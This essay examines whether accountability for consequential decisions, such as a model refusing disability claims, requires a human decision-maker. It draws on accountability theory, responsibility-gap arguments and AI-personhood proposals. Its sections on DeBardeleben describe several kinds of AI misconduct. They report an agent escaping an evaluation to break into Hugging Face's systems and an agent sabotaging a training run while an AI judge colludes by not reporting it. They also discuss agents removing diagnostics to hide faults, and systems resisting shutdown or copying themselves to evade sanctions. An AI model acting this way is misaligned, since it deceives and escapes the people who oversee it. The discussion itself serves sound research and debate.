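# Does Accountability for Consequential Decisions Require a Human Decision-Maker?

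## What does it mean to be held accountable for a decision?

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and act on that judgment. Public offices, hospitals, courts and banks are accountable for the decisions they make about people. Until recently, a person made nearly all of those decisions, but software now makes or shapes many of them. Some argue that humans must still make decisions about a person's benefits, treatment, liberty or life, because only a human can explain them, answer for them and bear a penalty. Others think the organisations that build and use the software can be held accountable. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "accountability", so the term needs to be defined first.

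Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide 10,000 disability claims a year. The model is software that estimates, from patterns in past claims, whether an applicant qualifies. An officer may or may not review its output. The model sometimes makes mistakes, as the officers did before it, and this year one of its mistakes leads the office to send a refusal letter to a woman who meets every condition for the benefit.

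She may want the money, which means a corrected decision, and compensation for the months without it, when she paid the rent late and took out a loan. She may want reasons from a person who owes them to her and can answer her questions. She may want whoever was careless to suffer for it. And she may want the office to make sure that the next applicant with her condition does not get the same letter.

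The claimant can get one of these without getting the others. A clerk can reverse the refusal without telling her anything, and an engineer can repair the model for future applicants without changing the decision on her claim. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, includes an argument that prevention may require only such a repair, with nobody punished. The chapter also discusses respect as a second purpose of holding people responsible, since a penalty affirms that the victim was wronged. Respect can be shown in other ways too. A funeral, for example, affirms the worth of the dead without accusing anyone. A sincere apology from the office might partly serve that purpose for the claimant.

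### The actor and the forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made England's landholders render a count of what they possessed, whereas authorities now render accounts to citizens. Mark Bovens (2007) traced this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* while examining whether the European Union suffered from an accountability deficit. He found that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", including fairness, efficiency, openness and integrity. He therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later work on algorithms has adopted this definition.

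In the claimant's case, the actor is the benefits office or someone in it, since Bovens allows the actor to be a person or an organisation. Suppose the forum is an appeals tribunal. The office must first inform the tribunal by sending it the application, the doctors' letters, the model's output and the rule that turned this output into a refusal. On the reading of Bovens in *Accountability Capture* (2025), any record-keeping can support accountability if the records help someone give an account to a forum. But the office must also justify its decision by defending the view that a person with these letters did not qualify.

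Then the tribunal asks questions, such as why a specialist's letter counted for so little and whether the model could read a scanned page at all. If the office can only send the same printout again, it has failed at this stage, however complete the printout is. Next the tribunal judges the refusal to be wrong. As a consequence, it overturns the decision and orders the office to pay the arrears.

Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot formally punish anyone but still gets people redress. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from a body other than the one that investigated, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then presses the minister. They need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, or the office under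 scrutiny is merely volunteering information. Some scholars disagree and consider reporting, justifying and debating enough for accountability.

The claimant can be part of the forum. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), being harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person standing to demand explanations. With that standing she can write to the office, but she cannot fine it or overturn its decision, so in practice she relies on the power of a tribunal. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes building this into the definition of accountability by adding the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum and giving courts the role of arbiter.

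She can also turn to forums other than courts. Bovens lists political forums such as parliament, administrative ones such as ombudsmen and audit offices, professional ones such as a doctors' disciplinary tribunal, and social ones such as charities and interest groups, although he doubts that social forums usually have the power to judge and sanction. These forums apply different standards, so the office that refused her could satisfy one and fail another. A court asks whether the refusal was lawful, while an audit office may ask whether the model saved money.

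The forum has the opposite difficulty when it looks for its actor, because many people have had a hand in the refusal. Bovens describes four ways to choose:

- treat the organisation as the actor, which spares the forum from working out who did what;
- start with the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers;
- hold any member answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets;
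- judge each individual by his or her own contribution, which he finds morally the most adequate when penalties are at stake.

More parties contribute to a decision when a model makes it. One is the developer, the organisation that built the model. Another is the deployer, here the benefits office, which chose to use it on people's claims. If the office appoints an overseer, a person who reviews the model's decisions and has formal power to change them, she contributes as well. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, matches each party to the records a forum could demand from it. The developer can produce evaluation reports, the deployer its policies and audit trail, and the overseer her review notes and sign-off.

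### Answering, deserving blame and having to pay

Several neighbouring ideas often stand in for accountability, and each of them can be present without it.

Answerability means being open to a legitimate demand for one's reasons, whether or not one is at fault. Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, contrasts the answerable person, who explains what good she saw in acting as she did, with an eyewitness, who reports what happened. A printout that lists which entries lowered the claimant's score is closer to an eyewitness report, because it gives causes rather than the justification she asked for.

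Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, yet the child's parents may ask him to account for his part in the death, and he would wrong them if he dismissed it as none of his business. Kiener argues that a person who causes a harm is answerable for it if she already had a duty to guard against such harms. He concedes that most philosophers do not accept this. On Shoemaker's rival view, which he cites, people answer only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. The case is easier when an officer reads the claimant's file carefully and makes a reasonable mistake, because the refusal came from her judgment. She owes the claimant her reasons but does not deserve blame.

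To be blameworthy is to deserve blame. An officer who meets a monthly target by refusing claims without opening the files deserves blame, and the manager who set the target might too.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist where nobody deserves blame. If the law makes the office pay arrears with interest on every wrongful refusal, the office must pay even when all its staff were careful. Kiener distinguishes this strict liability from answerability by what happens when a person shows that she was careful. Showing this can clear an answerable person of blame, but it makes no difference to strict liability.

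Transparency is the availability of information. The office could publish the model's code, its error rates and its instructions to staff, and still have no duty to reply to the claimant. Bovens counts openness as a precondition of accountability, because forums need information. But nobody in particular has to read, ask about or judge what the office publishes.

A forward-looking duty is a responsibility that comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. For example, before the model handles its first claim, someone at the office should check that it can read a scanned letter. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes afterwards, although he adds that officials who expect questions later tend to act differently beforehand. The two are connected in the claimant's case because, if nobody had the job of checking, the tribunal will struggle to find a person whose conduct it can examine.

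### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person is blameworthy only if she could influence the outcome (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what was at stake and what was likely to go wrong (the epistemic condition).

People can be held accountable for what they should have known as much as for what they knew. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light, causes an accident and turns out not to have known the rule. She is still responsible, because knowing the rule is part of a driver's job. Likewise, an officer at the benefits office cannot excuse herself by saying she never read the guidance on the model's known weaknesses if reading it was part of her job.

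Control is harder to pin down because it depends on which moment one considers. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure, loses control of the car and injures a cyclist. He has no control at the moment of the crash, but he knew of the risk and weighed it before getting into the car, so the chapter concludes that he is responsible for what followed. Philosophers who disagree, including Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, require control over the course of events after it has begun. This requirement leads them to worry about a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

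The disagreement affects who at the benefits office could deserve blame. An officer who has forty seconds per claim and no access to the doctors' letters does not know enough to spot the error, and one who cannot change the result has no control over it. The director who bought the model had control when she signed the contract, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew, or should have found out, about how the model fails.

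### Which decisions count, and four ways to make them

A decision is consequential when it changes what a person may have or do in a way that matters to the course of her life, and she cannot easily avoid or undo it. A decision about a disability benefit meets both conditions, since the claimant lives on the benefit and no other office grants it. The office's choice of which mail to open first is normally not consequential, but it would be if some applicants had to wait a year as a result.

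European data protection law has a similar test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision under this rule (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

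The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different relations a person can have to a consequential decision. Baum and Laux propose a causal test to distinguish them, based on whether there would be a decision if the human did nothing. If there would not, the human is a gate. If there would, and the human can still step in, the human is a switch. The test applies to the benefits office as follows.

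| Arrangement | What the officer does | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides with advice | Reads the file, sees the model's recommendation, decides | No decision |
| Human approves each output | Accepts or rejects the model's decision on the claim | No decision |
| Human monitors and can intervene | Watches decisions go out, stops or changes some | The model's decision stands |
| No human in single cases | Sets rules beforehand or checks samples afterwards | The model's decision stands |

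The officer is a gate in both of the top rows, so causation alone does not distinguish those rows. It also helps to use Baum and Laux's distinction between a person who forms her judgment independently of the system and one who forms it through the system. An officer who decides before she looks at the model's recommendation gives the claimant a second opinion, but one who starts from the recommendation and looks for reasons to depart from it may add little, even if her job description says that she decides.

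Monitoring requires that an officer can act before a decision takes effect, however long that takes. Holding letters overnight while she looks through them counts as monitoring. Weekly checks of letters already posted belong in the bottom row, because they can change how the model treats later applicants but come too late to stop the claimant from being refused.

Staff's actual powers can differ from their formal role. In late 2025 Australia made a tool for classifying aged-care funding mandatory. Human assessors gathered the data, the tool turned it into a funding level, and the assessors could not override the result. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the department had since received 834 requests for internal review. On the causal test these assessors look like gates, since nothing happens without their data, but they did not decide the funding level.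 Baum and Laux allow for such cases by holding that the right causal position is not enough without the information, capacity and authority to use it.

Approval can mean just as little when the person approving a decision cannot change it. Australia's disability insurance agency promised that "Plans will always be approved by real people who are trained NDIS staff." Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* quoted that promise alongside a Guardian report on an internal briefing, which suggested that computers would generate the plans and that staff would be unable to amend them. The agency could keep its promise even if the briefing was accurate.

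### Two claims that often travel together

The claim that some human must be accountable for every consequential decision is different from the claim that a human must make every such decision, but people often assert them together, as if the second only explained what the first means.

Making a decision and being accountable for it can each occur without the other. If an officer decides each claim by hand in an office that gives no reasons and hears no appeals, no one is accountable, in Bovens's sense, for any of the decisions. A minister, however, answers to parliament for thousands of refusals that she never saw. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, extend this idea to software. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent answers her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She sets the rules beforehand, inspects the logs afterwards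 and revises the rules, and they argue that she remains answerable for messages she did not review. They make a philosophical argument about what she owes and offer no evidence on how well people in her position would meet that obligation.

Bovens's definition does not settle even the first claim, because his actor may be an organisation. Objections to automation in Australia also divide along this line. A bill introduced there in 2026 would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" (decisions that require discretion or judgment) in the disability insurance scheme. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected both that software would take over judgments people ordinarily make and that automated decisions would be harder to review. A stronger right of appeal would partly address the second objection but not the first.

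The need for an accountable human implies the need for a human decision-maker only if some part of accountability, most plausibly giving reasons, requires the person who explains a decision to have made it. The minister seems to be a counterexample, since ministers answer for decisions that others made. But a defender of this requirement can reply that there was always an officer under the minister who had read the file and decided, and whom the minister could ask for reasons. If the model refuses the claimant and nobody reviews the refusal, the minister has no such officer to ask.

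## Why might accountability need a human who decides?

Many people who want humans to keep making decisions cite a photograph of an old printed page that reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". They usually credit the page to IBM and date it to 1979.

Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979, turned up among their father's work papers, and was destroyed by a flood in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archive, where a member of staff searched the collection several times and could not find it. The page could still be genuine, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*,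 calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down". On IBM's own website, Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no reference.

People who enlarged the photograph have made out text showing through the paper. The text describes the computer's accountability as "none whatsoever" and its responsibility as performing "as pre-directed by the programmer". But nobody knows who wrote the page or what the trainer said about it, so we have to judge the sentence by the arguments we can make for it.

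### The argument in steps

Several steps are needed to get from the first half of the IBM sentence to the second:

1. Someone must be accountable for every consequential decision.
2. To be accountable for a decision, a party must be able to explain it, answer for it to the person affected, and lose something if it was a bad decision.
3. A computer can do none of these things.
4. So a computer cannot be accountable for a decision.
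5. So a human must make every consequential decision.

Explaining, answering and having something to lose each give a different reason for wanting a human, and the reasons are not equally strong.

### Explaining the decision

Suppose a benefits officer, rather than the model, refused the claimant. The claimant asks why, and the officer says she set aside the specialist's letter because it described an examination from two years ago. The claimant can reply that her condition does not improve with time. The officer is reporting her own reasons, which nobody else can do first-hand. A colleague who opens the file later may find good grounds for a refusal, but those grounds may have played no part in her decision.

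The philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a similar exchange in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*. Someone who is refused a loan by a financial adviser can ask for the adviser's reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or regulator. A computer can take in only what its designers prepared it for. In Goetze's example, a student who would qualify for a special offer can mention to an adviser that she is a student, but not to a program that has no way of recording it. Goetze argues that greater accuracy would not solve this, because even the most accurate system makes some errors and someone has to account for them.

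Language models complicate the point because they can give a fluent answer when asked why they refused a claim. In a comment on the blogger Andy Masley's essay about the IBM slogan, a reader argues that this might not help, because an AI would produce a plausible story unconnected to its computation. A driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed, the reader says, but it is based on thinking that took place. This contrast depends on people reporting their own reasons accurately, which they do not always do.

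The need for the decider's own reasons also depends on the decision. Goetze accepts that a loan decision based on a fixed credit-score procedure could be essentially the same whether a human or a computer makes it. If the benefits office refuses everyone with savings above a set limit, anyone who knows the limit can fully explain the refusal to the claimant. The officer's own account matters most when the decision requires judgment, such as deciding how much weight to give a doctor's letter.

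### Answering to the person affected

Suppose the office's software sends the claimant a letter apologising for her distress. People who apologise accept that they did wrong and commit to acting differently. People who justify a decision stake their own judgment on it, and may have to take it back. The software can produce the words of either without taking on these commitments. Goetze thinks we can be confident that no existing computer system is a moral agent, and asks what good it would do to blame one.

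The person who answers for a decision may not need to have made it. Goetze points to parents, who apologise for what their child did, explain it, discipline the child and clean up the mess. They did not control the child, and we do not blame them as we would if they had done the harm themselves. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement", in which one party's identity is so bound up with another's that it is unclear where the first party's agency ends. On this account, developers and deployers are entangled with their systems through their professional roles, so they should be available to explain a system's decisions, replace a system they cannot explain, apologise for its mistakes and try to repair them. Goetze says the theory still needs more detail.

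We accept a parent's apology for a young child partly because the child is too young to give a proper one. If a grown man injures a cyclist, the cyclist wants an apology from him, not from his mother. The model is more like the young child, since it cannot apologise at all, so an apology from the office's director does not replace a better one. But an officer who misread a claimant's file could apologise for misjudging her, while the director can apologise only for having used a model that got her case wrong. That may satisfy a claimant who wants the office to admit its mistake, but not one who wanted somebody to have considered her case.

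### Having something to lose

The prospect of losing a job, a licence or their liberty can influence how people decide. Bovens expected a similar effect on officials who know they will be questioned later.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that when an institution gives authority to a person, her future depends partly on how she uses it. When it gives authority to an AI system, the consequences of a bad action fall on the people and organisations around the system, not on the component that chose the action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

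His main example is a physics simulation that keeps failing. Someone could make it finish by loosening the accuracy it must reach or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong, but either shortcut would hide evidence that the results may be worthless. A scientist tempted to do this knows that her institution may find out and limit what she is allowed to do in future. An AI agent rewarded for finished runs does not have this reason to hold back. It might make the change even if it predicts that doing so will conceal the fault, because predicting consequences does not give it a future of its own to protect.

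A benefits officer who clears a backlog by refusing every claim that includes an unreadable letter risks her job if anyone checks, whereas a model that has learned to refuse such claims faces no penalty.

DeBardeleben accepts that engineers can retrain a model, restrict it or shut it down, but he does not count this as accountability, because a sanction affects the future of the person who acted, who can anticipate it, whereas retraining changes the model. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, thinks the ability to change the model is what matters. He argues that social punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. A company can alter its software directly, which nobody may do to a bad driver's brain, and it can record everything a self-driving car does. After a Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco, he estimated that human drivers probably hit 75 to 150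 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of those drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate.

Masley's remedy works well for failures that engineers have noticed. DeBardeleben is concerned with the moment of choice, when a person with something to lose has a reason to hesitate, even in cases that no engineer foresaw. He does not measure how much this helps, and he concedes that the pressure on humans is often weak and not always fair. The pressure can also lead people to make the wrong decision. If auditors question an officer about payments to ineligible people but never about wrongful refusals, she has a reason to refuse whenever she is in doubt.

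DeBardeleben also separates accountability from two things that people often offer in its place. The table applies his distinction to the benefits office.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | Example at the benefits office | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training the model not to treat an unreadable letter as missing evidence | Gives the model no stake in the outcome |
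| Accountability | The human who acts | An officer can lose her post for careless refusals | Does not transfer to a model that has nothing at stake |
| Liability | The deployer or developer | The office must pay arrears with interest | Affects the model only through how the office sets it up and uses it |

A model can therefore be well aligned without being accountable, and the office can be liable for a refusal that nothing deterred the model from making.

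DeBardeleben applies the distinction to an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that the agent took over several days, which no human had directed individually. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such tasks, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the objective it had been given.

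DeBardeleben thinks holding the deployer liable, as we do with autopilots and medical devices, is only part of the answer. He does not want to move blame from deployers to models, but he worries that liability settles who pays after a failure, whereas something must also stop a bad action before it takes effect. He would divide the work so that the process that proposes an action is not the only one that approves and audits it. At the benefits office, the model could propose a refusal and a separate reviewer with access to the original letters could check it.

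DeBardeleben argues that the reviewer must be truly independent. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Although he thinks only humans bear consequences in the relevant sense, he does not conclude that a human must make each decision. He would let either a human or an independent system approve sensitive actions.

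### Could the machine be the accountable party?

The argument also assumes that a computer cannot itself be accountable, which not everyone accepts. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) treats machines as objects that can still make decisions, with enough autonomy for accountability to be meaningful. It cites a view that a non-human agent can be accountable for an action but would need real intentions to be responsible for it. If accountability only means that someone checks an agent's actions and can correct them, the benefits model is accountable even if it cannot apologise for anything and has nothing to lose.

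Other proposals would give the machine something to lose. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law currently treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm that calls for a remedy, the law looks for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer or owner. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes a proposal to let AI systems and robots hold assets, so that they can be fined as corporations are.

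Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe how an AI itself might be held accountable. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, so an AI could be sanctioned without having a vote or anyone believing it is conscious. One of their models is maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it caused when its owners are out of reach. Another is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with and that capped the owner's liability. Similarly, an AI agent could be required to hold registered capital or insurance, and a court could seize its registration, ending its right to trade.

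Alexander and colleagues, however, argue that a suit against a ship or its cargo gives the court power over the property of absent owners without making the property responsible. A fund for the benefits model would work in much the same way, since the office would supply the money and so bear the loss. If the fund also capped what the office owed, as the *peculium* did, a claimant whose losses exceeded the cap would be worse off than if she could sue the office directly.

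Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that have no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. There may then be no one else to sanction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes preventing these cases instead. An agent without a clear owner could not be registered, and one whose owner was gone would lose its authority when its credentials expired. The benefits model does not raise this problem, because the office that uses it is known.

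Sanctions on software are also easy to evade. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a failed company can reopen under another name to escape its debts. They suggest giving agents persistent identities and recording which agent created which.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law cannot deter advanced AI systems merely by imposing duties and threatening penalties, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it has little more to lose. They would therefore let such systems make contracts, hold property and sue. The systems could then profit from peaceful trade, which would give the law a basis for enforceable duties. This requires only that the systems respond rationally to incentives, not that they are conscious. But Salib and Goldstein are writing about future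 systems that pursue long-term goals of their own and could end up in violent conflict with humans. A model that scores disability claims has no such goals, so owning property would not change how it scores them.

DeBardeleben thinks that giving AI systems such a stake could backfire. Most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. If developers gave them a strong interest in staying in operation, they might resist being shut down or conceal their defects. He accepts that sanctions could deter such a system, but only if they were reliable and did not give it new reasons to escape control. Human officials also hide mistakes to protect their careers, but their institutions do not have to create that motive.

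Salib and Goldstein would answer that advanced systems will have reasons to resist shutdown anyway, so rights give them something to gain by cooperating. The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems each side has in mind. DeBardeleben has the stronger argument about systems without a motive to survive, because the remedy would give them a reason to resist shutdown.

Some proposals would give AI systems property that does not work as a stake, because a court could never take it away as a penalty. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI legally own its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computing power it needs, as rights that are inalienable in the way bodily integrity is. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI rights would not make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system, as some fear, since the law already balances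 rights against each other and could permit a shutdown with due process.

Lawmakers have so far been reluctant to grant AI systems legal personhood. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports an analysis by Baeyaert, who notes that the European Union withdrew its proposal for "electronic personhood" and favours limited recognition of AI systems, with final liability remaining with humans. Even a model with a bank account could only pay the claimant. It could not apologise to her, and she would not learn from the payment why it refused her claim. It is reasonable to accept that the systems a benefits office might use today cannot be the accountable party.

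### From an accountable person to a person who decides

Even if a computer cannot be accountable, a person can answer for a decision they did not make, as the minister does for refusals she never saw. Someone can also be accountable when no one decided the individual case. A law that sets the pension age settles many claims and cannot itself be accountable, yet nobody concludes that an official must decide in each case who is old enough. The legislators who passed the law answer for it.

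One could reply that human legislators did decide, but they decided on a rule, not on each claim. The director of the benefits office also made a decision when she chose the model and the score below which it refuses a claim. If choices like these count as a human deciding, the conclusion is true but allows almost everything its supporters oppose.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes automation as the delegation of a subordinate task by an agent capable of accountability. In its example of how delegation can go wrong, a woman who evaluates candidates has had too little training to know the limits of her tool, and her managers strongly encourage her to use it for everything. Responsibility is then spread between her and her managers.

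The conclusion that a human must decide each case depends on a further premise, that only the person who decided a case can be accountable for it, or at least that nobody else will be in practice. There are several ways to defend this premise.

The most direct argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that when a model refuses a claim, the minister has no officer to ask for reasons. This argument applies mainly to decisions that take judgment. Even for those, a critic can ask whether the claimant needs someone's actual reasons for the decision or reasons that show it was right. A tribunal can overturn a refusal without knowing what anyone was thinking. But if the claimant wants to know whether the office took her seriously, she needs to know the actual reasons of the person who refused her.

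A second defence is that whoever makes the decision has to fear sanctions. Its supporters would have to show that pressure on the people who set up the model is too remote to improve its decisions. At the benefits office, that pressure could have more effect than pressure on an officer, since a director who fears for her post can change how the model handles all 10,000 claims, while a frightened officer can only be more careful with her own. It also matters whether the person under pressure has a real choice. *Expressing Accountability Patterns* quotes the view that a puppet "is not a legitimate object of accountability", and an officer who must send out whatever the model decides is close to being one.

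One could also claim that dignity entitles people to a human judgment, but this would be a reason for human decisions even if accountability were possible without them.

The remaining defence is a practical one, that a claimant knows whom to ask when an officer signs each refusal. If a model refuses her claim, the developer, the director and the staff who scanned her letters can each blame the others. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud quotes, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". An office could avoid this by naming one person in advance who must answer for everything the model does, even if no officer decides each claim. The claimant would then have someone to question, but that person might have had little control over the refusal and no way to foresee it. It is disputed whether anyone would deserve blame in that case.

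## If a machine decides, is nobody responsible?

A director who has agreed to answer for everything a model does may have had no way to foresee that it would refuse a particular claim. Some philosophers conclude that nobody would deserve blame for that refusal, and that such cases will become common as machines learn for themselves. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

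### How a programmer loses control

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. He too thinks responsibility depends on control and knowledge, and an operator gets both from the machine's manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

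Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole, because a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody blames him, and society bears the loss. Matthias accepts this for the occasional accident, but he thinks learning machines will produce more and more such cases.

In his next version, the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, stores the pictures with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that took it there. The programmer can reply that his method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was not in his program.

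In Matthias's account, programmers lose control gradually as they adopt new techniques:

- With a conventional program, the programmer writes every line, so any error is hers and she can find it.
- With an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, she no longer decides the order in which the computer applies the rules, but she can still read and correct them.
- With a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, she has no rules to read and can only test the network on examples.
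- With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error while in use, even the tests go out of date, and she has to permit errors because the system learns from them.
- With genetic programming, in which a simulated evolution produces the program, she does not write the program at all.
- With an autonomous agent, which acts out of her sight, she may hear of a fault only when it is too late to step in.

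The operator often cannot take over the control that the programmer has lost. Some machines have more information than she does, or work too fast for her to follow. Others are used where no expert is available, such as a system that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would defeat its purpose. Matthias also thinks society will not give up machines like these. If he is right, we must either blame people for what they could not control, which is unjust, or find some other way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

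The benefits model fits this argument only in part. Suppose it learned from past claims and does not change after the office installs it. The office can test it on closed claims. If one refusal in twenty turns out to be wrong, and the model refuses 4,000 of the 10,000 claims each year, the director knows it will refuse about 200 eligible people a year, though she does not know which ones.

Matthias would reject this answer. In his view a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. He is right that the director could not foresee this woman's refusal. But the director could have changed the cut-off or sent doubtful claims to an officer, and she accepted 200 wrongful refusals instead.

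Matthias's cancer example has the same weakness. The programmer made the system err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse, and Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms. But the programmer made that choice and could defend it to a patient who had a needless scare. If he deserves no blame, it is because he chose well, not because he lacked control.

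### The programmer, the officer and the machine

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that in a just war, somebody must be open to blame for each death. Otherwise, he thinks, we treat our enemies like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were, and that a court cannot try a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.

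He then asks whom we could blame if such a weapon committed a war crime.

The programmer is responsible if she was negligent. If she was careful, she has two excuses. She may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from its surroundings will make choices that she neither controls nor predicts, so she fails both the control condition and the epistemic condition for responsibility. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after they leave home.

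The officer who ordered the attack looks like a better candidate, but Sparrow argues that he fails the control condition too. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that a shell may land off target, and we hold him responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning would apply if the weapon were merely unpredictable. But this weapon also chooses whom to attack, so the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame him.

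The machine itself fails a different condition, because we cannot punish it. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or damage it, but Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers. Its suffering would also have to move us as a person's does, so that we would owe it amends if we had punished it while it was innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, they would be moral persons, and we would have to mourn them as we mourn soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

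Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A commander who sends a child to kill someone does not control what the child does, even if the child is more likely than a bomb dropped from a great height to kill the right person. But the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, too independent for us to attribute their actions to the people who deploy them but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. An army that uses them must then be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

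The argument does not apply to something well below this middle ground, such as an artillery shell, whose user remains responsible. Sparrow thought the same was true of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, and it seems true of the benefits model too. The model gives each claim a score, and the director decided which scores lead to a refusal. It has no aims of its own that could affect what follows from her decision, so by Sparrow's own test she is responsible for the result, just as an artillery officer is responsible for a shell's effects.

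Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement as battles became too fast for human decisions and enemies attacked the radio links. He also does not think that approval always solves the problem. A fighter pilot may rely on software to tell friend from foe. If the software is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible.

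### Four things that can go missing

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame, but a claimant can lack other things besides someone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, each of which can occur without the others.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could predict or prevent | No one could have foreseen that the model would misread this letter |
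| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis | An officer cannot tell the claimant why she accepted the model's refusal |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders can hardly examine | The office cannot tell the tribunal how the model weighs letters, because the developer keeps this secret |
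| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits | No one thinks it is their job to check that the model can read scanned letters |

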